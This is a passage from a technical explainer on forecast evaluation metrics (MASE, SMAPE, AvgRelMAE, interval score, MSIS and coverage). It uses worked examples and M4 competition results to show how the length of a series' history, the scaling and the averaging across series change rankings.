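If a company's sales have grown by exactly 10% a year to 1,000 units and keep growing at that rate, they will be 1,100 next year and the naive forecast will miss by 100. When a series only rises, its changes add up to the last value minus the first, so the scale with m = 1 is that difference divided by the number of changes.

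| Past changes | First value | Scale | MASE of naive forecast | SMAPE of naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 386 | 61.4 | 1.63 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 22 | 24.4 | 4.09 | 9.5 |

Adding thirty years of records multiplies the score by 2.5, although the forecast and the outcome are the same. It also multiplies this company's weight in any average, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A misses the company's sales by 100 units and method B by 80. On another, stable series with a scale of 10, A misses by 8 and B by 12.

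| History used for the growing series | Average MASE of A | Average MASE of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 changes | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40 changes | 2.45 | 2.24 |

A is ahead until somebody digitises the company's archives.

Castle and colleagues showed when this happens by deriving approximate expected scores for one-step naive forecasts. They considered three kinds of series, each with independent normal variation of mean μ and standard deviation σ. Below, T is the number of past changes, φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability, and g = exp(μ + σ²/2) is the expected growth factor per period. The SMAPE formulas assume that μ is positive.

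| What varies around μ | Expected MASE | Expected SMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| The values themselves | 1 | 113 σ / μ |
| The changes, starting from zero | 1 | 200 / (2T + 1) × [(2σ/μ) φ(μ/σ) + 2Φ(μ/σ) − 1] |
| The changes in the logarithm | g^T ÷ the mean of 1, g, …, g^(T−1) | 200 (g − 1) / (g + 1) |

In the middle row, SMAPE shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, because the level keeps rising while the errors stay the same size. The last row describes series that grow by percentages, as the company's sales do. For these series, MASE changes with T and SMAPE does not. MASE simplifies to T(g − 1) / (1 − g^(−T)), which for a long history is close to T(g − 1), so doubling the history doubles the score. If the series shrinks, large early changes inflate the scale, and MASE tends towards zero as T grows.

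The approximations replace the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. When Castle and colleagues simulated series of 15 observations, the naive forecast's average MASE was 1.14 for values that vary around a fixed mean, while the approximation gives 1. The average is higher because a scale that is too small raises the ratio more than a scale that is too large by the same amount lowers it. For growth rates with μ = 0.025 and σ = 0.1, the average MASE was 1.4, while the formula gives 1.26. SMAPE was 8.3, but the formula gives only 3.0 because it ignores the noise, which is larger than the growth here. The team found these settings representative of M4's yearly series.

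Their largest demonstration used the artificial yearly series again, with six years to forecast. They lengthened the history from 28 years to 250, and in one version gave the methods only the last 40. Cardt is a combined method the team developed after M4.

| Years in the series | Years used to forecast | Theta: MASE | Theta: SMAPE | Cardt: MASE | Cardt: SMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 4.00 | 16.56 | 3.22 | 13.87 |
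| 250 | Last 40 | 23.26 | 17.12 | 16.62 | 14.00 |
| 250 | All 250 | 25.68 | 28.20 | 15.90 | 22.51 |

Theta forecasts about as well from the last 40 years of data as it did from 28, and its SMAPE barely changes. But its MASE is almost six times as high, because the scale is calculated over a history that includes two centuries of much smaller numbers.

Restricting Cardt to the last 40 years of data improves its SMAPE from 22.51 to 14.00 but worsens its MASE from 15.90 to 16.62. This is probably because the fastest-growing series, which have the smallest scales relative to their current size, dominate the average MASE.

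Real collections mix short and long histories. M4's monthly series, for example, range from 42 to 2,794 values. Computing every scale from the same number of recent years would keep the length of a series' history from determining its weight, but it would make the scale noisier for series with plenty of usable history.

Dividing errors by the mean of the series, another common way to remove units, does not solve the problem. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) points out that such measures can change dramatically when new data extend a trend. For the company growing at 10%, using 40 past changes instead of 10 lowers the mean from 650 to 263, almost the same proportional drop as in MASE's scale.

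### Constant series and structural breaks

If the in-sample data never change, or repeat exactly from season to season, the scale is zero and MASE is infinite or undefined. Castle and colleagues set MASE to zero for such series, which gives every method a perfect score on them. sktime's function returns a very large number, so one such series can dominate the average. Leaving these series out and reporting how many there were is safer than either approach.

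Nearly constant series are riskier because no rule catches them. If 24 monthly values change only once, by one unit, the scale with m = 1 is 1/23. A forecast that is off by one unit then has a MASE of 23, which adds more to an average across series than twenty series with a MASE of 1.

A structural break, a sudden and lasting change in the series, can have the opposite effect. Suppose the shop moved to a busier street at the start of year 2 and has sold 100 more units every month since. All twelve seasonal differences now include the move, so the scale rises from 4.5 to 104.5. The seasonal naive forecast still misses the first three months of year 3 by 5 units on average, but its MASE drops from 1.11 to 0.05, so the shop adds almost nothing to an average across series. With m = 1, the move affects only one difference, and the scale rises from 9.6 to 10.3. A shift in level therefore distorts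 a seasonal scale far more than a one-step scale, especially when the history is short.

### Averaging ratios: the case for a geometric mean

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object to the way MASE combines series. They show that it is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios. Each ratio is the method's mean absolute error on a series divided by the naive forecast's, and its weight is the number of forecasts for that series. Suppose a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another. With equal weights, the ratios 1/2 and 2 average to 1.25, so the benchmark looks better. If the two swap roles, the average is still 1.25, so each appears to be 25% worse than the other.

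The arithmetic mean of error ratios always gives more weight to an increase in error than to the reverse decrease. Reducing an error from A to B improves the ratio by 1 − B/A, while increasing it from B to A worsens the ratio by A/B − 1, which is larger. Davydenko and Fildes also warn that short series can have very small naive errors by chance, and dividing by them produces outliers.

Their alternative, the average relative mean absolute error (AvgRelMAE), divides by a benchmark's error on the same test periods and takes the geometric mean:

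AvgRelMAE = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × …)^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + …)),

where rᵢ is the ratio for series i and nᵢ its number of forecasts. Ratios of 1/2 and 2 now give exactly 1.

They used it to test whether manual adjustments improved monthly demand forecasts for 412 products of a European maker of household and personal care goods. Software had produced the forecasts, and the company's experts had adjusted 4,779 of them by hand.

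| Measure | Software forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The experts appear to have made the forecasts less accurate when scored by MAPE, but more accurate by the other measures. The improvement is about 6% by MASE and 10% by AvgRelMAE, so on these data, dropping MAPE made more difference than replacing MASE with AvgRelMAE. The choice between MASE and AvgRelMAE matters most for the 3,394 upward adjustments, where MASE shows no change and AvgRelMAE shows a 4% improvement.

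The objection about halving and doubling is strongest when someone compares a MASE with 1. When two methods are compared with each other, both have their errors divided by the same scale, so a unit of error on a given series adds equally to both methods' scores. Series with small scales still count for more, and here the geometric mean has a real advantage, because dividing one method's AvgRelMAE by another's cancels the benchmark. For methods A and B above, the error ratios are 100/80 and 8/12, and their geometric mean is 0.91, so A is 9% better regardless of the length of the archives.

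The geometric mean also has drawbacks. Reducing an error from 1 unit to 0.1 on one series fully offsets an increase from 100 to 1,000 on another, even if both products cost the same. A method with no error on one series would get a perfect overall score, so Davydenko and Fildes require every mean absolute error to be above zero. The median is also no longer guaranteed to be the best forecast. With a single forecast per series, the measure rewards methods that are often almost exactly right, even if they sometimes miss badly. In Davydenko and Fildes's experiments, this bias became negligible once each series had more than four forecasts.

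Hyndman and Koehler's *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* gives a related reason for scaling by in-sample errors. Measures that compare average errors on the test data need several forecasts of the same series, so they cannot assess accuracy at a single horizon from one origin. MASE's scale comes from the history, so it is available even when there is only one outcome to score.

*A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) argues that MASE suits the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to check whether two methods differ by more than chance. The test divides the average difference between the methods' losses over time by its standard error, so it requires losses with well-behaved means and variances, which MASE provides and several other criteria do not. On a single series, the scale does not affect the test because it multiplies the average difference and its standard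 error by the same factor.

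## Computing the interval score and MSIS for 95% intervals

The interval score is the width of a prediction interval plus a penalty for any miss. For an interval from l to u with a target coverage of 1 − α, and an outcome y, the score is

- u − l if the outcome lies inside the interval,
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if it lies below,
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u) if it lies above.

For 95% intervals, α is 0.05 and 2/α is 40, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of width. The multiplier is 20 for 90% intervals and 200 for 99% intervals.

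The shop owner's 95% interval for January ran from 77.2 to 96.8. Three possible sales figures would score as follows.

| January sales | Width | Distance outside | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 (hit) | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 19.6 |
| 97 (near miss) | 19.6 | 0.2 | 8 | 27.6 |
| 110 (far miss) | 19.6 | 13.2 | 528 | 547.6 |

Every outcome inside the interval gets the same score. The penalty for a miss starts from zero at the bound, so a near miss adds little to the score, but the far miss scores 28 times as much as a hit.

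Gneiting and Raftery (2007) introduced the name "interval score" and showed that the score is proper. They trace it back at least to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), and some software still calls it the Winkler score. Hamill and Wilks (1995) used an equivalent score for 50% weather intervals and remarked that a strategy for gaming it "was not obvious".

M4 adopted a scaled version. R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition update* (2017), which appeared just before the competition opened, announced a prize for the accuracy of 95% intervals and gave the formula for the average interval score. MSIS divides that average by Q, the same in-sample scale as in MASE:

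MSIS = the mean interval score over the h test values, divided by Q.

A function that computes MSIS therefore needs the in-sample data and the seasonal period as well as the bounds and outcomes. *Interval estimate accuracy measures* (conformalForecast, 2026) documents one such function and a separate one for the unscaled score.

For the shop, Q is 4.5. The table gives scores for three sets of intervals centred on the "seasonal naive + 4.5" forecasts of 86.5, 82.5 and 94.5.

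| | Outcome | Score, ±9.8 | Score, ±2 | Score, zero width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 88 | 19.6 | 4 | 60 |
| February | 80 | 19.6 | 24 | 100 |
| March | 97 | 19.6 | 24 | 100 |
| Mean | | 19.6 | 17.3 | 86.7 |
| MSIS | | 4.36 | 3.85 | 19.26 |

The widest intervals use the owner's standard deviation of 5 and contain all three outcomes. The ±2 intervals contain only January's outcome, but they have a lower MSIS because they miss the other two by just half a unit. Three outcomes are too few to tell whether the owner was too cautious or sales were unusually predictable that winter.

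An interval of zero width is a point forecast, f. Any error then puts the actual value, y, outside the interval, so the score is 40 × |y − f| and the MSIS is 40 times the MASE. The shop's forecasts have a MASE of 0.4815, so with zero-width intervals their MSIS would be 40 × 0.4815 = 19.26.

### Why the best bounds are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles

The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for the lower bound at τ = α/2 and one for the upper bound at τ = 1 − α/2. If the outcome is inside the interval, the two losses add up to

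(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l).

If the outcome is above the interval, they add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u).

Multiplying each by 2/α gives the interval score, and the case below the interval mirrors the one above. With January sales of 97, the loss is 0.025 × 19.8 = 0.495 at the lower bound and 0.975 × 0.2 = 0.195 at the upper one. Their sum, 0.69, times 40 is 27.6, as in the first table. (With the doubled version of pinball loss that some packages use, the factor is 1/α.)

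Each bound contributes its own loss, so the forecaster can choose the two bounds separately. Expected pinball loss is lowest at the quantile for its level, so the best bounds are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. They form an equal-tailed, or central, interval, which has the same probability of a miss on each side.

As with MASE, dividing by Q does not change which forecast is best, so MSIS stays proper.

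Other scores reward the same two quantiles. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, describe a large family of them, made by applying an increasing function to the bounds and the outcome before computing the pinball losses. With logarithms, for example, width becomes the ratio of the upper bound to the lower, and misses also count as ratios. They prove that within this family only the interval score treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when someone adds a constant to both the interval and the outcome. (Scores that always rank forecasts identically count as one here.)

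### What a wrong interval costs

Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An interval from −c to c then has an expected score, at the 95% level, of

2c + 80 × [φ(c) − c(1 − Φ(c))],

where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and cumulative probability. The first term is the width and the second is the expected penalty.

| Interval | Bounds | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
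|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | ±1.96 | 95.0% | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 |
| 20% too narrow | ±1.57 | 88.3% | 3.14 | 2.00 | 5.14 |
| 20% too wide | ±2.35 | 98.1% | 4.70 | 0.25 | 4.96 |
| 90% interval | ±1.64 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.67 | 4.96 |
| 99% interval | ±2.58 | 99.0% | 5.15 | 0.13 | 5.28 |
| Half the correct width | ±0.98 | 67.3% | 1.96 | 6.92 | 8.88 |
| Twice the correct width | ±3.92 | 99.99% | 7.84 | 0.00 | 7.84 |
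| Correct width, centre 0.5 too high | −1.46 to 2.46 | 92.1% | 3.92 | 1.37 | 5.29 |
| Zero width | 0 | 0% | 0 | 31.92 | 31.92 |

The expected score changes slowly near its minimum. An interval that is 20% too wide scores 6% worse than the correct one, and so does a 90% interval scored as if it were a 95% one. An interval that is too narrow scores worse than one that is too wide by the same amount, because an extra unit of width adds at most one unit to the score, while a missing unit can add a penalty of up to 40. A forecaster who is unsure of the standard deviation should therefore err on the wide side.

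The scores above are for a standard deviation of 1 and grow in proportion to it. The owner's bell curve for January has a standard deviation of 5, so its correct interval has an expected score of 23.4. The expected absolute error of the best point forecast is 0.80 for the standard normal and also grows in proportion to the standard deviation. If errors are normal and the forecasts are ideal, MSIS should therefore be about 5.9 times MASE. A much higher ratio suggests intervals of the wrong width, fat tails or both.

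### Few misses, large penalties

Correct 95% intervals miss one outcome in twenty, so a single series is weak evidence of whether the bounds are in the right place. If misses at different steps were independent, correct intervals would give the following numbers of misses per series at M4's horizons.

| M4 series | Horizon | Expected misses | Chance of no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 0.3 | 74% |
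| Quarterly | 8 | 0.4 | 66% |
| Monthly | 18 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Weekly | 13 | 0.65 | 51% |
| Daily | 14 | 0.7 | 49% |
| Hourly | 48 | 2.4 | 9% |

Forecast errors from one origin tend to have the same sign, so misses cluster in fewer series, and series without a miss are more common than they would be if the errors were independent. When no observation falls outside its interval, MSIS is the average width divided by Q, and narrower intervals would have scored better as long as they still contained every observation.

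*How confident are you?*, a Modern Forecasting blog post on interval accuracy, simulates ten years of monthly data, holds out the last 24 months, and compares several versions of exponential smoothing. The version with the true parameters had an interval score of 504.8, and the version with estimated parameters had 431.8. All 24 outcomes lay inside both sets of intervals, so the second version scored better only because its intervals were narrower. But over 1,000 such series, the version with the true parameters scored 4% better.

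In the normal example, the interval that is 20% too narrow scores better than the correct one on 89% of single outcomes and on about 56% of series with six independent outcomes. Its expected score is still worse, because it scores worse less often but by a larger margin. A comparison needs roughly 280 independent outcomes before the expected gap of 0.46 is twice its standard error. A competition with thousands of series can supply that many, but a company with a dozen products and one test period cannot.

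Fat tails make the noise worse. A table in *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts* (Taylor, 2021) compares the normal distribution with a Student t distribution, a common model for data with extreme values. With four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1, the t distribution has the same 95% interval as the standard normal, ±1.96, but values outside the interval tend to be further from it.

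| Outcomes | Best 95% interval | Expected score | Standard deviation of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ±1.96 | 4.68 | 4.5 |
| Student t | ±1.96 | 5.65 | 12.8 |

With the t distribution, estimating the expected score equally precisely takes about eight times as many outcomes. One extreme month can then decide which of two methods ranks first. It is sensible to check whether the ranking changes without the few series that contribute most to the average, but dropping them from the published score would favour intervals that are too narrow.

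MSIS divides by the same scale as MASE, so it has all the faults of that scale. Changing m from 12 to 1 lowers the MSIS of the shop's ±9.8 intervals from 4.36 to 2.04. For the nearly constant series with a scale of 1/23, the penalty for a one-unit miss is 40 × 23 = 920.

Published MSIS values can differ for the same reason. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (Wang, Kang and Li, 2022) uses seasonal periods of 52, 7 and 168 for weekly, daily and hourly series. M4 used 1, 1 and 24, so identical intervals for these series would get different MSIS values in the two sources.

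### What the two bounds leave out

A predictive distribution with half its probability near 78 and half near 96 could have the same 95% interval as the owner's bell curve. Both would get the same MSIS, even though sales of 87 are very likely under the bell curve and almost impossible under the other distribution. A forecaster's 50% interval can also be badly wrong without affecting the score. The weighted interval score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) cover more of the distribution.

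The point forecast doesn't enter the formula either, and it need not lie inside the interval. Taylor notes that for some distributions the interval doesn't contain the mean. Suppose the owner adds a 2% chance that a hotel chain orders 10,000 extra units in January. The mean rises from 87 to 287, but the 95% interval only widens from 77.2–96.8 to 77.2–99.8. That is still the best interval to report, because raising the upper bound far enough to include the large order would add almost 10,000 units of width every time, while the expected penalty it avoids is about 8,000.

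Such an interval does not show how bad the worst cases could be. Taylor proposes using expectiles as the bounds instead. Expectiles generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median, so they depend on how far outcomes lie beyond them. At the level where the expectile interval for the normal distribution is ±1.96, the interval for the Student t distribution above is ±2.50. Taylor acknowledges that few people understand expectiles, whereas a 95% interval has a plain meaning.

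### Coverage and ACD as diagnostics

A poor MSIS doesn't reveal what went wrong. In the normal example, the interval that is 20% too narrow and the 99% interval have similar expected scores, 5.14 and 5.28, but need opposite corrections. Their coverage, 88% and 99%, shows which is which. University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, the organisers' page, explains that M4 ranked intervals by MSIS and also reported the absolute coverage difference:

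ACD = |coverage − 0.95|.

For the shop, the ±9.8 intervals contain all three outcomes, so their ACD is 0.05. The ±2 intervals contain one of three, so theirs is 0.62.

ACD is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether coverage is too low or too high. Coverage of 90% and coverage of 100% both give an ACD of 0.05. Coverage also doesn't show which bound the outcomes crossed. It can be exactly 95% even when every miss is above the interval, so it helps to report the shares of outcomes above and below the interval separately.

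Short series also limit how low the ACD can go. With six outcomes, coverage can be 100% or 83% but nothing in between, so the ACD of a single series is never below 0.05. Even with correct intervals, the average ACD across many such series would be about 0.07 if outcomes were independent. Pooling all the outcomes before taking the absolute value removes this limit, but then series with too much coverage can cancel out series with too little. Modern Forecasting notes that 40 outcomes are needed to expect even one above the 97.5% quantile.

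Coverage is a poor basis for ranking, even with plenty of data. Modern Forecasting's simulation of 1,000 series gave these results, with widths and scores shown relative to the third row.

| Exponential smoothing model | Coverage | ACD | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the seasonal pattern | 95.8% | 0.008 | 2.25 | 2.09 |
| Adds a trend that isn't there | 91.0% | 0.040 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
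| Right structure, estimated parameters | 93.8% | 0.012 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right structure, true parameters | 95.1% | 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The model that omits the seasonal pattern treats seasonal variation as noise, so its intervals are wide enough to contain that variation. Its coverage is closer to 95% than that of the correctly structured model with estimated parameters, but its intervals are more than twice as wide. The correctly structured model's coverage is below 95% because the software leaves out the uncertainty in the estimated parameters.

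The same conflict appears in real data. In their paper on trimming, Wang and Kang's team averaged the forecasts and intervals of up to 15 exponential smoothing models. They compared using all the models with several ways of selecting a subset, including their own method, RAD, which selects models based on their robustness, accuracy and diversity. The M4 results for three of the options are below, where relative width is the average interval width divided by the mean of the series.

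| Models averaged | Coverage | Outcomes above | Outcomes below | Relative width | MSIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.3% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 1.41 | 24.7 |
| Chosen for diversity only | 92.9% | 5.0% | 2.1% | 2.46 | 48.8 |
| RAD | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 14.2 |

RAD has the worst coverage of the three and by far the best MSIS. Wang and colleagues note that some exponential smoothing models produce unrealistically wide intervals. They removed the most extreme ones beforehand, but judging by the widths, others probably remained and inflated the averages. For all three options, more outcomes lie above the intervals than below them, so the upper bounds need more correction than the lower bounds.

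RAD's MASE is 1.52, so its MSIS is 9.4 times its MASE, compared with the ideal 5.9 for normal errors. Its advantage doesn't carry over to the older M3 data, where averaging all the models gave better coverage (92.8% against 91.1%) and a better MSIS (11.4 against 13.1).

### Gaming coverage

A forecaster can achieve 95% coverage without knowing anything about the series by randomly giving an enormous interval 95% of the time and, the other 5%, an interval that is almost certain to miss the actual value.

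Taylor describes a version that also passes a well-known statistical test by Christoffersen. The test checks that 2.5% of outcomes fall on each side and that misses don't follow a pattern over time. Suppose January's sales are certain to lie between 0 and 200, and the owner's bell curve describes them well. The gaming forecaster draws one of three intervals at random:

| Interval | Probability | Result | Average score |
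|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | 95% | Always a hit | 200 |
| 200 to 200 | 2.5% | Outcome always below | 4,520 |
| 0 to 0 | 2.5% | Outcome always above | 3,480 |

Long-run coverage is 95%, and misses occur at random, split equally between the two sides. The expected interval score is 390, compared with 23.4 for the honest interval, so the trick fails under MSIS.

Taylor argues that the weakness still matters, because some evaluations use only calibration tests, and a forecaster who cheats only some of the time might still get a competitive score. He proposes testing whether the forecast bounds help predict the misses. Here they predict them perfectly, since anyone who sees the interval "200 to 200" knows that the outcome will fall below it.

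### When perfect forecasts have the wrong coverage

For counts and other data with few possible values, even correct intervals may not have 95% coverage. The spare part that sells 10 units in 40% of months and none in the others has a 2.5% quantile of 0 and a 97.5% quantile of 10. The correct interval, 0 to 10, contains every outcome, so its ACD is 0.05. A forecaster could reach 95% coverage only by giving a wrong interval in some months.

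Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which the quantiles aren't unique. A count is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the forecaster has to give an 80% interval. Each unit by which the count falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
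| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All four intervals are valid answers with the same expected score, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. A test that requires exactly 80% would eventually reject three of them, and a test that accepts any coverage of at least 80% could never detect intervals that are too wide. Brehmer and Gneiting point out that comparing average scores remains valid for such data, which include many retail sales series.

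### Equal-tailed or shortest?

The term "95% interval" is ambiguous because many intervals have that coverage. People often want the shortest. For a symmetric distribution with a single peak, the shortest interval is also the equal-tailed one, but for a skewed distribution they differ.

Suppose waiting times at a call centre average 10 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most likely.

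| 95% interval | From | To | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 0.3 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 10.1 | 46.8 |
| Shortest | 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

The shortest interval is 18% narrower than the equal-tailed interval and has the same coverage, but its expected score is 7% worse. It misses only long waits, which can be very long, and the interval score's penalty grows with how far a wait exceeds the upper limit. A method that produces the shortest interval will therefore tend to score worse than one that uses equally good information to produce the equal-tailed interval.

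Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, see this as a serious problem. They imagine a researcher who receives two sets of intervals and knows the target coverage but not which quantiles the forecasters used. In one example, outcomes follow a skewed distribution and the target coverage is 75%. The shortest correct interval has a width of 0.13 and an interval score of 0.29. A second interval is wider, at 0.19, and covers only 70% of outcomes, but it gets a better score, 0.26, because its bounds are closer to the equal-tailed quantiles. A researcher who cares only about width and coverage would prefer the first interval.

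One obvious alternative is to require correct coverage and then prefer the shorter interval. That rule disqualifies a forecaster with 94.9% coverage, and it cannot rank two forecasters who both fall short.

Another is to score width and hits directly, for example by deducting 0.1 points per unit of width and giving one point for a hit. The owner's correct interval for January, which is 19.6 units wide, would lose 1.96 points and earn 0.95 on average, for a net loss of 1.01. A zero-width interval would do better, with a score of about zero, because it loses nothing for width and almost never hits. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 5, the correct interval would lose only 0.39 points for width and come out ahead, with an average net gain of 0.56. Askanazi and colleagues call this problem Casella's paradox: for any fixed deduction per unit of width, the zero-width interval scores best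 when the series is uncertain enough. The interval score avoids this because its penalty for a miss grows with the distance of the miss. For normal outcomes, the zero-width interval scores 6.8 times as badly on average as the correct one, whatever the standard deviation.

Askanazi and colleagues suspected that no satisfactory score for the shortest interval existed. Brehmer and Gneiting later proved this for broad classes of distributions, and one of their examples, which comes from earlier work by Frongillo and Kash, shows why. At the 95% level it runs as follows:

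- Distribution A spreads 95% of its probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 5% evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest 95% interval is 0 to 1.
- Distribution B spreads the 95% evenly between 0 and 2 instead. Its shortest 95% interval is 0 to 2.
- A mixture of 99% A and 1% B has slightly less than 95% of its probability between 0 and 1. To make up the difference, the interval has to extend all the way to 2.

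The shortest interval for the mixture stays at 0 to 2 however small B's share is, unless it is zero. A score that rewarded the shortest interval would have to rate 0 to 1 better than 0 to 2 under A, by some definite margin. Expected scores change only in proportion to B's share, so if that share is small enough, 0 to 1 still scores better under the mixture, and the score fails to reward the shortest interval there. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open the case of distributions that give every value some probability density, such as mixtures of normal distributions, which their proof does not cover.

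Askanazi and colleagues suggest replacing intervals with full predictive distributions, which contain more information and have well-understood proper scores. Brehmer and Gneiting also regard full distributions as the gold standard, but for intervals they recommend the equal-tailed kind together with the interval score. Both papers mention another advantage of the equal-tailed interval, which is that it remains equal-tailed after a change of scale. If a forecaster computes it for the logarithm of sales and converts the bounds back, the result is the equal-tailed interval for sales. A shortest interval converted this way is generally no longer the shortest.

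The difficulty that Askanazi and colleagues describe arises only when forecasters don't know which quantiles to aim for. An organiser can remove it by asking for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles instead of "a 95% interval". M4's published formula implied the same two quantiles, so an entrant who submitted the shortest intervals for skewed series was submitting different quantiles from the ones M4 scored.

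## Why two forecasts can swap places when the metric changes

Two metrics can rank the same pair of forecasts in opposite orders for three reasons. They may weight the series differently, they may score different parts of the predictive distribution, or they may have different targets, meaning that different forecasts achieve the best expected score. Real results usually mix these causes, so each constructed case below isolates one.

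### SMAPE against MASE: how much each series counts

Suppose methods P and Q each forecast one value in each of two series, and the outcomes are 1,000 and 20. Both series moved by an average of 10 units per step in the past, so the scale in MASE is 10 for both.

| Series | Method | Forecast | Absolute error | SMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (outcome 1,000) | P | 1,010 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
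| | Q | 1,004 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Small (outcome 20) | P | 24 | 4 | 18.2 | 0.4 |
| | Q | 28 | 8 | 33.3 | 0.8 |
| Average | P | | | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| | Q | | | 16.9 | 0.6 |

P scores better overall on SMAPE and Q on MASE, even though both metrics rank Q first on the large series and P first on the small one. The overall rankings differ only because of the averaging across series.

Q's error is 6 units smaller than P's on the large series and 4 units larger on the small one. P has the better average whenever a unit of error on the small series counts more than 6/4 = 1.5 times as much as a unit on the large one. The two count equally in MASE, but in SMAPE a unit on the small series adds more than 40 times as much, because SMAPE divides errors by the level of the series and MASE divides them by its past variability. The textbook chapter *Error measures*, which Kolassa co-wrote, similarly describes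 MAPE as a sum of absolute errors weighted by the reciprocals of the outcomes.

Neither set of weights depends on what an error costs. If a unit of error costs the same in both series, Q is the better method, with a total error of 12 units against 14 for P. MASE ranks Q first only because the two scales happen to be equal. If the small series had moved by 5 units a step instead of 10, P would have won on MASE too, with 0.9 against 1.0 for Q.

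An analyst can check for this cause in real results by dividing the average level of each series by its MASE scale, grouping the series by that ratio, and comparing the methods within each group. The ratios here are roughly 100 and 2. If one method wins where the ratio is high and the other where it is low, the ranking depends on how the metric weights the series. It also helps to check whether a few series determine the result. According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate in the first M competition because it had the lowest root mean squared error. Chatfield then found that five of the 1,001 series dominated that ranking. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, traced the problem to the different scales of the series. SMAPE and MASE remove the units, but as P and Q show, they can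 still give series very unequal weights.

SMAPE and MASE can also disagree about a single outcome if one forecast is too low and the other too high. For an outcome of 100, a forecast of 90 has the smaller absolute error and so the better MASE, but a forecast of 111 has the better SMAPE (10.4 against 10.5), because SMAPE penalises a low forecast more than a high one that misses by the same amount. Comparing the methods' average signed errors shows whether one tends to forecast too low and the other too high.

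### MASE against MSIS: the centre and the tails

In the next case, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Method A has the right centre but a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. Method B has the right standard deviation, but its centre is 0.5 too high.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% interval | −0.98 to 0.98 | −1.46 to 2.46 |
| Expected absolute error | 0.80 | 0.90 |
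| Expected interval score | 8.88 | 5.29 |
| Outcomes below the interval | 16.4% | 7.2% |
| Outcomes above the interval | 16.4% | 0.7% |

MASE and MSIS divide the errors and the interval scores by the same in-sample scale, so A has the better MASE and B has the better MSIS. A's overconfidence doesn't affect its MASE, which ignores the bounds, but both of its bounds are in the wrong place, which worsens its MSIS. B's bounds are also wrong, but by less.

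Whether the ranking reverses depends on how large the two faults are. If A's standard deviation were 20% too small instead of 50%, A would have an interval score of 5.14 and would rank first on both metrics.

Dividing MSIS by MASE is a quick check, but it detects only one of these faults. The ratio is 11.1 for A, far above the 5.9 expected from ideal forecasts with normal errors. For B it is 5.9, because a misplaced centre worsens both scores by a similar proportion. The shares of outcomes outside each bound show both faults. A has far too many misses on both sides, so its intervals are too narrow. B has about ten times as many outcomes below its interval as above, so its centre is too high.

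Someone who needs both a number and a range could use A's centre with intervals of the correct width instead of choosing between the two methods. This would have an absolute error of 0.80 and an interval score of 4.68, which beats or equals both methods on both metrics. With real data, the user could widen A's intervals to match A's own past errors.

How much the two rankings differ depends on the data. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.02 between the two rankings for intermittent demand, so a method's place in one gave almost no information about its place in the other.

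### MSIS against coverage: right on average or right each time

In the last case, the outcomes are normal with mean zero, but their standard deviation alternates between 1 in calm periods and 3 in volatile ones. One forecaster knows only the long-run distribution and always gives its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, ±4.93. A second knows which kind of period is coming and adjusts the interval to match. The table also includes a third forecaster, who adjusts the interval too but always makes it 10% too narrow.

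| 95% interval | Coverage, calm | Coverage, volatile | Coverage, all | ACD | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (±4.93) | 100% | 90% | 95% | 0 | 12.38 |
| Adjusted (±1.96 or ±5.88) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 9.35 |
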